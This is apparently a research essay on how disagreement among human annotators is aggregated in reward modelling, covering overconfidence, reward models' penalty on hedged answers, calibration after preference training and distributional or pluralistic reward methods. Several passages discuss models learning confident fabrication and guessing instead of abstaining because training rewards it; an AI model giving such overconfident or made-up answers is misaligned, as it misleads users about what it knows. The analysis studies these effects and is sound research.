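Outvoting a minority is sometimes right. Errors in the replies contributed to 14% to 24% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified. If most annotators notice that a reply names the wrong president and a few miss it, a reward model that follows the majority doesn't lose a preference worth keeping.

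Using the majority label exaggerates the majority's share when 70% of people have the same taste, but it improves accuracy when each annotator independently has a 70% chance of spotting an error. If an error is subtle enough that only 30% of annotators spot it, most of a nine-person panel will miss it 90% of the time, so the size of a minority doesn't show whether it is mistaken.

We also can't assume that the majority judged more carefully than the minority. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

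The most informative test would be to show dissenting annotators what they may have missed and ask them again. Someone who chose the wrong president by mistake should switch after seeing a reliable source, but someone who prefers a 53-word answer about necklaces has no reason to. In the running example, annotator 1 might abandon "yes" after reading a study of employment, which would suggest that the choice reflected a belief. If annotator 1 accepts the study and still prefers "yes", perhaps because it is plain and direct, the choice reflects a preference that evidence can't correct.

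Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference that researchers can check without knowing the right answer. The person should choose the same way when the question is repeated later or reworded, and the choice should fit their other choices and predict what they actually do. By these standards, someone who favours short replies across dozens of prompts has a preference, while someone who favours them once may have clicked carelessly. Such consistency rules out slips, but only new evidence can show whether the preference reflects a belief or a taste.

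Annotators' written reasons can help show whether dissenters missed a fact, wanted something else or understood the question differently. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected explanations for 44% of the 233,319 comparisons in a new dataset, Community Alignment, which also has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can compare these reasons where several people explained their judgments of the same replies.

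Some outvoted preferences reflect moral disagreement rather than mistakes or differences in taste. One MultiPref prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply offered suggestions, and the other said physical discipline is unacceptable. To protect animals, a developer may favor the second reply even if many annotators prefer the first. That decision overrules a real preference and needs a moral justification, which counting votes or claiming to have removed noise can't provide. In the Pell Grant example, by contrast, the minority's preference had the stronger claim but still lost.

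Few existing datasets allow these tests. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets rarely ask the same person about the same reply twice, and they suggest adding a small set of repeated items. A developer could focus those repeats, and requests for annotators' reasons, on pairs on which the first few annotators disagreed.

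## Does aggregation make models overconfident?

The argument that aggregation makes language models overconfident has four steps:

1. Annotators disagree about which replies are better.
2. A reward model gives each reply one score, which cannot show the disagreement.
3. Training concentrates the policy's probability on high-scoring replies.
4. The trained model therefore sounds surer than its annotators are as a group.

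The conclusion follows only if we also assume that confident replies score higher than hedged ones. Concentration makes a model repeat one reply, and a model that always repeats "it depends" doesn't sound confident.

The premise that annotators disagree is safe, since they diverged on 24% to 39% of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues studied. The premise about scores is too strong, because when annotators split on a pair, its fitted scores move closer together. Fang and colleagues point out that this is the only way a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement. On new pairs, though, the gap between scores barely tracks disagreement. How far training concentrates the policy depends on β.

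"Overconfident" can mean more confident than the annotators were as a group, or more confident than the model's accuracy warrants. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example of the difference in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* If 60% of annotators choose a label and a model predicts that label with 100% confidence, its calibration error is zero as long as the majority label counts as correct, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who chose differently. The argument about aggregation concerns the first meaning, but most experiments measure the second because they use trivia questions, which have answer keys.

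### What the running example predicts

Annotators 1 and 2 are mirror images, so the running example can vary disagreement while keeping the group's attitude to hedging fixed. Suppose people like annotator 1 supply a share w of the labels and people like annotator 2 supply the rest. Whatever w is, "it depends" wins 57.7% of its comparisons on average. The figure for "yes" rises with w:

average win rate of "yes" = 0.030 + 0.863w.

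The fitted scores rank replies by these averages, so "yes" ranks above "it depends" when the "yes" camp supplies more than about 63% of the labels. The table compares the choices the group would make among all three replies with the outputs of a policy trained on the fitted scores, using β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model. Each cell gives the percentages for "yes", "it depends" and "no".

| Labels from people like annotator 1 | Group's choices | Trained policy |
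|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 / 20 / 40 | 4 / 92 / 4 |
| 60% | 48 / 20 / 32 | 31 / 69 / 0 |
| 70% | 56 / 20 / 24 | 83 / 17 / 0 |
| 80% | 63 / 20 / 17 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| 100% | 79 / 20 / 1 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

With an even split, aggregation makes the model hedge far more than either annotator would. At 70%, the policy overstates the group's confidence, and "no" disappears even though it would be nearly a quarter of the group's choices. But the policy is most confident in the last row, where the annotators agree. Most of the sharpening comes from the small β. With β = 1, the same scores at 70% would give "yes" 45% and "it depends" 38%, so the policy would hedge more than the group.

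The threshold also depends on how developers combine the labels. Majority labels from large panels would lower it to about 60%, and averaging the annotators' separate scores would raise it to about 69%.

All of this assumes that both annotators find "it depends" tolerable. Suppose instead that each ranks it last, giving it a probability of 1% and the other camp's answer 20%. "It depends" then wins only 3% of its comparisons, whatever the split between the camps. Win rates average 50% across all the replies, so some other reply always scores higher. With an even split, the trained policy sometimes gives a flat "yes" and sometimes a flat "no". If 55% of the labels come from the "yes" camp, it says "yes" about 77% of the time at β = 0.1. With only one annotator, it says "yes" almost every time. Someone who reads a single reply sees no doubt expressed in any of these cases, so whether trained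 models sound too sure depends heavily on what annotators think of hedging.

### How reward models score hedged replies

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant questions about capital cities, each followed by different openings to an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average. Emphatic ones, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", scored −1.86.

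They then looked for the same pattern in four datasets used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. So annotators were biased against hedging but not in favour of emphasis.

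The reward model's penalty looks much larger than the annotators' bias. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one wins 99.7% of the time. Part of the difference between the penalty and the bias may come from the test, because the openings had no answer attached and the reward model would rarely have seen such fragments. The hedged texts in the datasets may also have been worse in other ways.

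A model can sound sure without emphasis, just by not hedging. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the beginning of an AI system's answer, and the participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of replies in which one was known to be better and attached a random confidence score to each reply, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3. When the text was otherwise identical, reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher score, whether the reply was good or bad. This result is compatible with people having no preference for emphasis, because a score of 3 or less is a strong hedge.

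Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack replies with explicit confidence scores. Annotators could therefore seldom disagree about such scores, and the reward models must have generalised from something else.

The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the top model on RewardBench 2 at the time and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They put either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the same answer. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

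Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's embeddings, the lists of numbers behind its scores, over hedged answers and subtracted the average over direct answers. They treated the difference as a direction representing hedging, and removing it from every reply's embedding reduced the bias in all five models. Before the correction, the models scored direct wording higher whether or not the answer was right. Afterwards, each model still scored direct wording higher where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but scored hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

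A similar correction for the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high" had mixed results. The table shows the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model had picked the correct answer.

| Reward model | Before | Half-strength correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
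| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The full correction more than halved the correlation in two models. It evidently removed useful information about correctness along with the bias in their response to confidence labels.

Reward models can also learn to score hedged replies higher. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a 2026 study of reward models, the chosen replies in one model's training pairs happened to contain more hedges than the rejected ones. The correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen replies were also longer and more often had exclamation marks, so the pairs don't isolate the effect of hedging. Still, the result suggests that a reward model with a single score can favour hedging if the labels it is trained on favour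 hedged replies.

### A shared dislike needs only one annotator

These findings support a rival explanation that doesn't depend on disagreement between annotators. If every annotator dislikes hedged replies, a reward model trained on any one of them will learn to penalise hedging. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues for a strong version of this view, in which confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF because raters penalise replies that admit uncertainty. The argument is philosophical and the paper reports no new measurements. Zhou and colleagues' data suggest a milder bias than DeVilling assumes.

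The two repairs are also evidence against blaming aggregation. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to score better replies higher when they came with high confidence scores, and worse replies higher when they came with low ones. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained with this reward model, had a calibration error on grade-school mathematics 6.44 percentage points lower than with standard training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Neither this method nor Fein and colleagues' correction separates the annotators or records their disagreements. The repairs don't identify the original cause of overconfidence, but they show that one pooled score per reply can reward appropriate doubt.

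Aggregation can still amplify a shared dislike of hedging. Suppose every annotator independently prefers a plain reply to a hedged version of it 55% of the time. A reward model trained on all the labels learns a reward gap of 0.20 between the two. At β = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to give either version then gives the plain one 88% of the time. If developers keep only the majority's choice from panels of nine, 62% of the labels favour the plain reply, the reward gap grows to 0.50, and the policy gives the plain version more than 99% of the time. Majority labels make the problem worse here, but a small β greatly amplifies the annotators' slight preference even without them.

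When annotators disagree about hedging itself, keeping all their labels can prevent the policy from moving to an extreme. If half of them always prefer the plain version and half always prefer the hedged one, the reward model scores the two versions equally and the policy keeps the reference model's mixture of them. Training on only one half's labels would have pushed the policy toward always hedging or never hedging.

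### Calibration before and after preference training

Early evidence that this training changes expressed confidence comes from older models. Zhou and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than emphatic expressions, while the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. Leng and colleagues asked models from 2023 and 2024 to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were more varied before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale after it.

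More recent open models show the same general pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after all the training that follows pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 with the chat format. When the models instead stated a percentage for each option, the average error rose from 0.39 to 0.61 in the chat format.

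Part of models' overconfidence depends on whether an answer is attributed to them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers as either the model's own or the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The number of annotators can't explain this difference, since both conditions used the same trained models.

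Comparing only the first and last versions of a model doesn't show which training step made it overconfident. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore tested each published stage of Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1, on 22,267 trivia questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. The table counts answers with at least 95% confidence, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

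| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 63 | 4% |
| After fine-tuning on example replies | 258 | 8% |
| After direct preference optimisation | 621 | 12% |
| After training on checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of such answers, so only the pretrained model meets this standard. The number of confident correct answers also rose, so the share of errors grew much less than their number. The counts vary between the paper's tests (the pretrained Llama model has 38 confident errors in one and 63 in another), so the direction of change is more reliable than its exact size.

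Only one of these stages used preference data. Calibration worsened before that stage and again after it, when a program checked the answers. A second model, Zephyr, got its preference data from AI feedback instead of a crowd of people, and preference training still cut the entropy of the first token of its answers from 1.98 to 0.70.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model in several ways on the same data, which contained no human disagreement. For preference optimisation, the chosen reply was the correct label, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for some tasks, an empty string. Fine-tuning on the correct labels gave well-calibrated confidence, while preference optimisation and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Preference training can therefore cause overconfidence even when there are no opposing opinions to aggregate.

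A difference in training objectives helps explain this. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the example answer, and the model minimises that penalty by matching how often each answer occurs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore predicts that, after pretraining or fine-tuning, models should be calibrated on questions like those they trained on. Its theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, direct preference optimisation or training on checkable answers, but doesn't rule calibration out. The condition about similar questions may also explain why fine-tuning on general chat data hurt Tülu 3's calibration on trivia.

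Reinforcement learning doesn't damage every measure of confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that, among reasoning models, the confidence of those trained with reinforcement learning was the most useful for choosing between completed attempts. The confidence of fine-tuned models was more useful for judging, partway through an attempt, when it was safe to stop.

### Training on checkable answers

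When a program checks the answers, the incentive to be overconfident is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's evidence makes answer A 60% likely and answer B 40% likely. If it gives each answer in proportion to its probability, it is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always gives A, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore favours always giving the more likely answer, and the model gets no extra reward for mentioning that B was possible.

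*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats an argument from Adam Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Under such scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

Telling models about a penalty for wrong answers hasn't been enough to stop them from answering when unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 of the leading models at the time, telling them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 1 to 100, and allowing them to abstain. If a correct answer earns one point, a penalty of 25 makes answering worthwhile only above 96% confidence. The models almost never abstained, and as the penalty rose, their expected scores quickly fell below what they would have scored by always abstaining.

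Training on checkable answers may also make models worse at reporting that people disagree. Ni and colleagues asked models what share of annotators would call a post hateful, see a given kind of emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot reply to another. They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which rely on checkable rewards, with RLHF models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

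On items that had sharply divided annotators, the reasoning models predicted more accurately than the RLHF models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Making some of the reasoning models reason for longer didn't help, but asking the RLHF models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. In a sample of the models' explanations, the reasoning models usually assumed that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines the same way, whereas the RLHF models considered people's different backgrounds.

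Results were mixed on randomly chosen items, where the reasoning models were closer to the annotators' actual shares in 62% of comparisons. The evidence of harm is therefore strongest for contested items, where a warning about disagreement also matters most. Most of the reasoning models are smaller models distilled from R1, so they differ from their RLHF counterparts in more than the type of reward.

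No model was good at predicting which comparisons of chatbot responses people would disagree about. On HelpSteer2, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.23. Without better predictions, a model that flags disagreement will often flag the wrong questions.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary disagreement among annotators while holding their dislike of hedging fixed. They could start with pairs of replies that give the same answer, one plainly and one with a hedge. Simulated annotators would have one setting for their opinion on the question and another for how often they choose the plain reply. The researchers would then raise the share of annotators who hold the majority opinion from 50% to 100% without changing the second setting, and repeat the experiment with annotators who are indifferent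 to hedging.

In each condition, researchers would train one policy on all the labels, one on majority labels, and one on the same number of labels from a single annotator, keeping β and the reference model the same. They would then compare how often each policy hedges, how widely its answers vary, and whether its stated confidence matches the annotators' split.

If aggregation causes the overconfidence, the policies trained on several annotators should overstate the group's confidence even when no annotator dislikes hedging, and by more than the single-annotator policy overstates its annotator's confidence. If the cause is a shared dislike of hedging, the single-annotator policy would lose its hedges just as fast as the others. Repeating the test at several values of β would show how much of the excess confidence comes from concentration alone.

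In the closest existing study, *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifier networks on the same items, using either the full distribution of annotators' labels or only the majority label. The items were sentence pairs to judge for their logical relation, texts to rate for politeness, and images to categorise. Training on the full distribution brought predictions closer to the annotators' distribution on all three datasets, reducing the KL divergence by 13% to 32%, with no significant loss of accuracy.

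The classifiers' uncertainty also tracked the annotators' more closely. The correlation between a classifier's entropy and the annotators' entropy rose by 61% on average, and from 0.13 to 0.28 on the sentence pairs, which had 100 annotators each. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, a 2026 study of handwritten and synthetic digits, similarly found that models trained on people's graded labels reflected human uncertainty better than models trained on single labels.

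These results are good evidence that discarding minority labels makes classifiers overconfident. They don't show that pooling all the labels has the same effect, because the better-calibrated classifiers were also trained on pooled labels. A classifier can give each label its own probability, while a reward model must fit one score per reply, which a policy is then trained to maximise. Singh and colleagues also leave generative models to future work.

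Aggregation might also affect language models through labelled examples in their prompts, which *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024) studied. Different annotators can form the majority on different items, so the combined labels may not reflect any consistent view. The paper suggests that models then disregard the examples as noise and fall back on their prior predictions, though its evidence is correlational.

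Studies of preference training have each done part of the needed experiment. Zhang and colleagues compared training on all labels with training on majority labels, but didn't count hedges in a trained policy's replies. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the size of a simulated minority, but didn't measure how sure the model sounded. Researchers could combine the two designs with modest resources, because simulated annotators can judge as many pairs of replies that differ only in hedging as needed.

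## Reward models that keep a record of disagreement

A developer can keep a record of disagreement by changing what the reward model outputs, what annotators report, or how many reward models there are. Each option preserves different information, and none by itself makes the policy tell users about the disagreement.

### A distribution of scores for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each reply's single score with a distribution, a method they call distributional preference learning. In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model gives reply A a mean μ(A) and a standard deviation σ(A), which describe how scores vary across annotators and other hidden influences. The loss when someone prefers A to B is

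−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A one-point lead predicts that A wins 76% of comparisons if both standard deviations are 1, but only 57% if both are 4. The model can therefore represent a near-even split without shrinking the gap between the means.

To measure hidden disagreement across a whole dataset, they compute

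r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of σ²),

which is the share of the variation in scores that the text of the replies accounts for. They tested the measure on a dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which reply was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined without a label for the criterion. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict, but their values differ so much that r² is useful mainly for comparing datasets under the same method.

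The distribution also lets developers train cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The two distributional models did worse, at 31% and 32%, when they ranked answers by mean score. Ranking by the 0.01 quantile, the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below, reduced the figures to 20% and 13%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points in the first model and didn't change in the second.

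A low quantile works here because a harmful answer scores well on one criterion and badly on the other. When annotators have different values, though, a low quantile penalises controversial answers, a flaw it shares with the cautious rule for uncertain rewards. With the score for "it depends" set to zero, the scores for "yes" from annotators 1 and 2 have a mean of −0.81 and a standard deviation of 2.19. The 0.01 quantile of a normal distribution with those values is −5.9, so using the quantile instead of the mean widens the lead of "it depends" from 0.81 to 5.9.

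Separate distributions also omit how the scores of different replies are correlated. In this example, "yes" and "no" have the same mean and standard deviation, but those numbers don't record that whoever likes one dislikes the other. Drawing the two scores independently would create imaginary annotators who like both answers or neither.

Zhang and colleagues improved the mean-and-variance model in two ways. They allowed the scores of two replies to be correlated during training, with a stronger correlation when more annotators declared a tie. They also trained on the full range of labels, counting a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. For HelpSteer2, they trained a classifier as well, to predict the distribution of annotators' five-point scores. The table shows how often each model predicted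 an annotator's preference and how well it detected diverging pairs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, improved | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
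| Classifier over five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The improved model detects disagreement without losing accuracy, whereas training with the original loss function made the model much less accurate. A detection score of 0.615 means that the model can tell a diverging pair from another pair only about 62% of the time. That may be enough to find divisive prompts in a large dataset, but too weak to decide whether a particular reply needs a warning.

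### Why the variances need an anchor

Comparisons don't uniquely determine the means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues point out that the predicted probabilities stay the same if you add a constant to every mean, as with single scores, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Since annotators compare only replies to the same prompt, each prompt could have its own constant and multiplier. A standard deviation of 2 on one prompt therefore doesn't necessarily indicate more disagreement than a standard deviation of 1 on another.

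Their solution adds two labels to each reply, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. These anchor labels amount to rating the reply poor, acceptable or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

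Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A reply that exceeds the first in 84% of judgements and the second in 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first figure were 69%, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2.

In the experiments, the anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. With MultiPref data and anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but fell from 59.3% to 58.2% on a second benchmark. The RewardBench improvement may come from the judge's additional quality ratings rather than from better estimates of disagreement. A single judge's score contains no record of how people's opinions vary, so a standard deviation fitted to it may reflect only how hard that score is to predict.

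Panels of people could supply more suitable anchors. The Malaysian participants who judged whether each reply was acceptable already applied one threshold. Asking them a second question, such as whether the reply is excellent, would supply the other.

### A set of reward functions that votes like the annotators

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward functions with weights that sum to one. For each pair of replies A and B, it compares p̂, the total weight of the functions that score A above B, with p̄, the share of annotators who prefer A. The set of functions is pairwise calibrated to within ε if the average of (p̂ − p̄)² across pairs is at most ε.

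Three equally weighted functions, each copying the ranking of one of annotators 3, 4 and 5, would reproduce the cycle in their majority preferences, which a single score cannot represent. Training requires several votes on each pair but no record of who cast them.

The set can be small even if the population is large. Suppose we pick k annotators at random and copy each one's rankings into a reward function. For any pair, the expected squared error of the sample's vote share is p̄(1 − p̄)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So 25 functions are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of about ten percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general unless P = NP, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

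In practice, they train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, and readjust the weights after each addition. On four datasets, two to four such models already matched the votes better than any single function that casts an all-or-nothing vote on each pair. This comparison favors the method, because on a pair that splits 70–30, an all-or-nothing vote has a squared error of at least 0.09, while a Bradley-Terry model can predict 70% exactly. But the comparison is appropriate for policies trained with a small β, because they nearly always give the higher-scoring reply.

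Without annotator identities, however, many sets fit the same votes. Both sets in the table below match the pooled comparison rates of annotators 1 and 2 on every pair.

| Ranking | Weight in set A | Weight in set B |
|---|---|---|
| "yes", "it depends", "no" | 0.423 | 0 |
| "no", "it depends", "yes" | 0.423 | 0 |
| "it depends", "yes", "no" | 0.077 | 0.289 |
| "it depends", "no", "yes" | 0.077 | 0.289 |
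| "yes", "no", "it depends" | 0 | 0.211 |
| "no", "yes", "it depends" | 0 | 0.211 |

"It depends" ranks first for 15% of the functions in set A and 58% of those in set B, while the annotators would choose it 20% of the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes can't determine how often people would put a reply first, and that developers would have to ask people to rank several replies or pick the best one. The functions in a calibrated set therefore don't necessarily correspond to any real group of people.

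### Why an ordinary ensemble is no substitute

The ensembles that developers use to measure estimation uncertainty resemble Halpern and colleagues' sets, but every ensemble member is trained to predict the same pooled rate. The members therefore differ only because of limited data and randomness in training.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings. The models' scores varied widely for a reply that correctly names Superman's creators, although people have little reason to disagree about who they are. More data would reduce such variation. If each model in an ensemble were trained on n choices from an evenly divided population, the standard deviation of their score gaps would be about 2/√n. It would fall from 0.2 at 100 choices to 0.02 at 10,000, even though the population remained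 just as divided.

An ensemble's variance can be low when annotators are deeply split, and high when they are unanimous but have judged too few examples. A mean-and-variance model instead captures variation in the labels, as *RewardUQ* notes, so a developer who wants both measures could train an ensemble of such models.

The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues with three possible answers and noisy rewards, ignoring the noise gave a policy a 39% chance of ending up worse than where it started. Penalising changes based on uncertain rewards cut that chance to 0.15%. In another experiment, they asked language models to represent a diverse population and give a wide range of scores to texts on which people would disagree. They then treated the middle of the range as the true reward and its width as noise. This makes the policy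 cautious about divisive texts, even though no amount of data would remove the disagreement.

### Asking annotators for probabilities

Park and colleagues propose that annotators report a probability for each reply instead of choosing one. Annotator 1 would report 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. Developers would no longer need the Luce rule to infer these numbers from choices, and they could decide openly among linear, geometric and other pooling rules. Averaging the reports would also avoid the inflated share that pairwise fitting gives "it depends".

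The reports also distinguish indecision (two answers of 50–50) from disagreement (100–0 and 0–100), but this is useful only if later steps keep the distinction. In Park and colleagues' training method, a program pools the reports on two replies, draws a winner at random from the pooled probabilities, and trains the policy on that winner and the loser. Over many draws, each reply wins roughly in proportion to its support, but the policy receives no information about whether people were undecided or disagreed with each other.

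People may also find it hard to express a preference as a probability, and they can exaggerate. Under linear pooling, someone who leans 60–40 can move the average further by reporting 100–0. Annotators find labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" easier to use, and Zhang and colleagues' improved model shows that such labels can be useful. But that model also treated correlation differently, so its better results don't show how much the graded labels contributed.

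### Separate rewards for people or groups

The fullest record of disagreement is a separate reward function for each person. Few people provide enough comparisons to train a whole model, so Park and colleagues train a shared network that turns each reply into a short list of features, then learn each person's own weights for those features. If there are too few data even for that, the method sorts people into clusters and learns one set of weights per cluster. With more clusters, each reward function fits its members better but has fewer comparisons to learn from. This trade-off matters for datasets such as PRISM, which contain few comparisons per person.

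Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making the service worse for anyone else. For example, an expert can get technical detail while a beginner gets an explanation from first principles. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. Gârbacea also cites systems that serve thousands of small personal add-ons from a single graphics processor.

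Gârbacea also responds to the worry that preferences are too unstable to learn, arguing that tastes in style are fairly stable and that models can treat passing moods differently. Others object that nobody could audit a system that behaves differently for every user. Gârbacea would therefore personalise style, tone and level of detail, require safeguards for value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

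The objection about manipulation is harder to answer. A system that has learned someone's values and weaknesses could persuade that person more effectively, and the profile it holds is sensitive. Gârbacea replies that aggregated models also influence people, by making them more alike, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. This is a reason to worry about both approaches, but it doesn't make a detailed personal profile safer. These risks also weaken the claim that nobody would be worse off.

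Personalisation can completely hide disagreement on contested questions. Annotator 1 would hear "yes" about the minimum wage, annotator 2 would hear "no", and neither would learn that the other answer exists. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore separates predicting one user's preferences from representing disagreement in a population. Personalisation is better suited to length, format and technical depth, which were among the common causes of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data.

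### From the reward to the reply

A reward model can record a split among annotators perfectly while the policy still gives everyone the same confident answer. The policy learns from one number per reply, whether that is a mean, a low quantile or another summary of the scores. Suppose 55% of annotators resemble annotator 1, the rest resemble annotator 2, and the policy can output only "yes" or "no". If it is trained on the average of their scores with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, it outputs "yes" about 99% of the time. The reward model still contains the standard deviations, but this training objective doesn't reward the policy for expressing them.

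As one remedy, Halpern and colleagues suggest training a policy on each reward function and drawing one at random for each request, in proportion to its weight. This keeps answers varied across many users, which they consider especially valuable for creative work. However, a person who asks about the minimum wage once still gets a single answer, with no sign that another user would have received the opposite one.

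Matching the population's overall shares can also hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one of which prefers an answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that reversed the two groups' preferences would still match the overall 50–50 split. They also warn that a wide spread of answers may reflect unsupported uncertainty instead of real disagreement.

A second remedy, and the one with the best evidence, is to present several views in one answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 political issues. Some answers argued for one side, while balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. On average, the two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5%. Participants' approval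 of the balanced answers was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side.

So people don't seem to demand an answer that takes their side. However, Stray and colleagues produced the balanced answers by prompting GPT-5.4, not by training a policy on a record of disagreement. They also measured approval rather than what readers learned about how opinion was divided. An answer that gave each side an equal paragraph would not show whether the split was 50–50 or 90–10.

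Evaluations can also discourage answers that present several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one benchmark asked an AI judge whether a whole reply represented a particular user's view, which often favoured replies that took one side. The paper instead checks whether the reply contains at least one perspective that matches the user's. This rewards replies for including more views, but a reply could pass by listing many views without indicating which are common.

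The third remedy is to state the disagreement directly, for example by reporting that 40% of a surveyed group favoured "yes", 40% favoured "no" and 20% said it depends. A single reply can then give both the views and the share of people who hold each one. Stray and colleagues' closing sentence comes closest to a test of this, but they didn't test it separately or include any figures.

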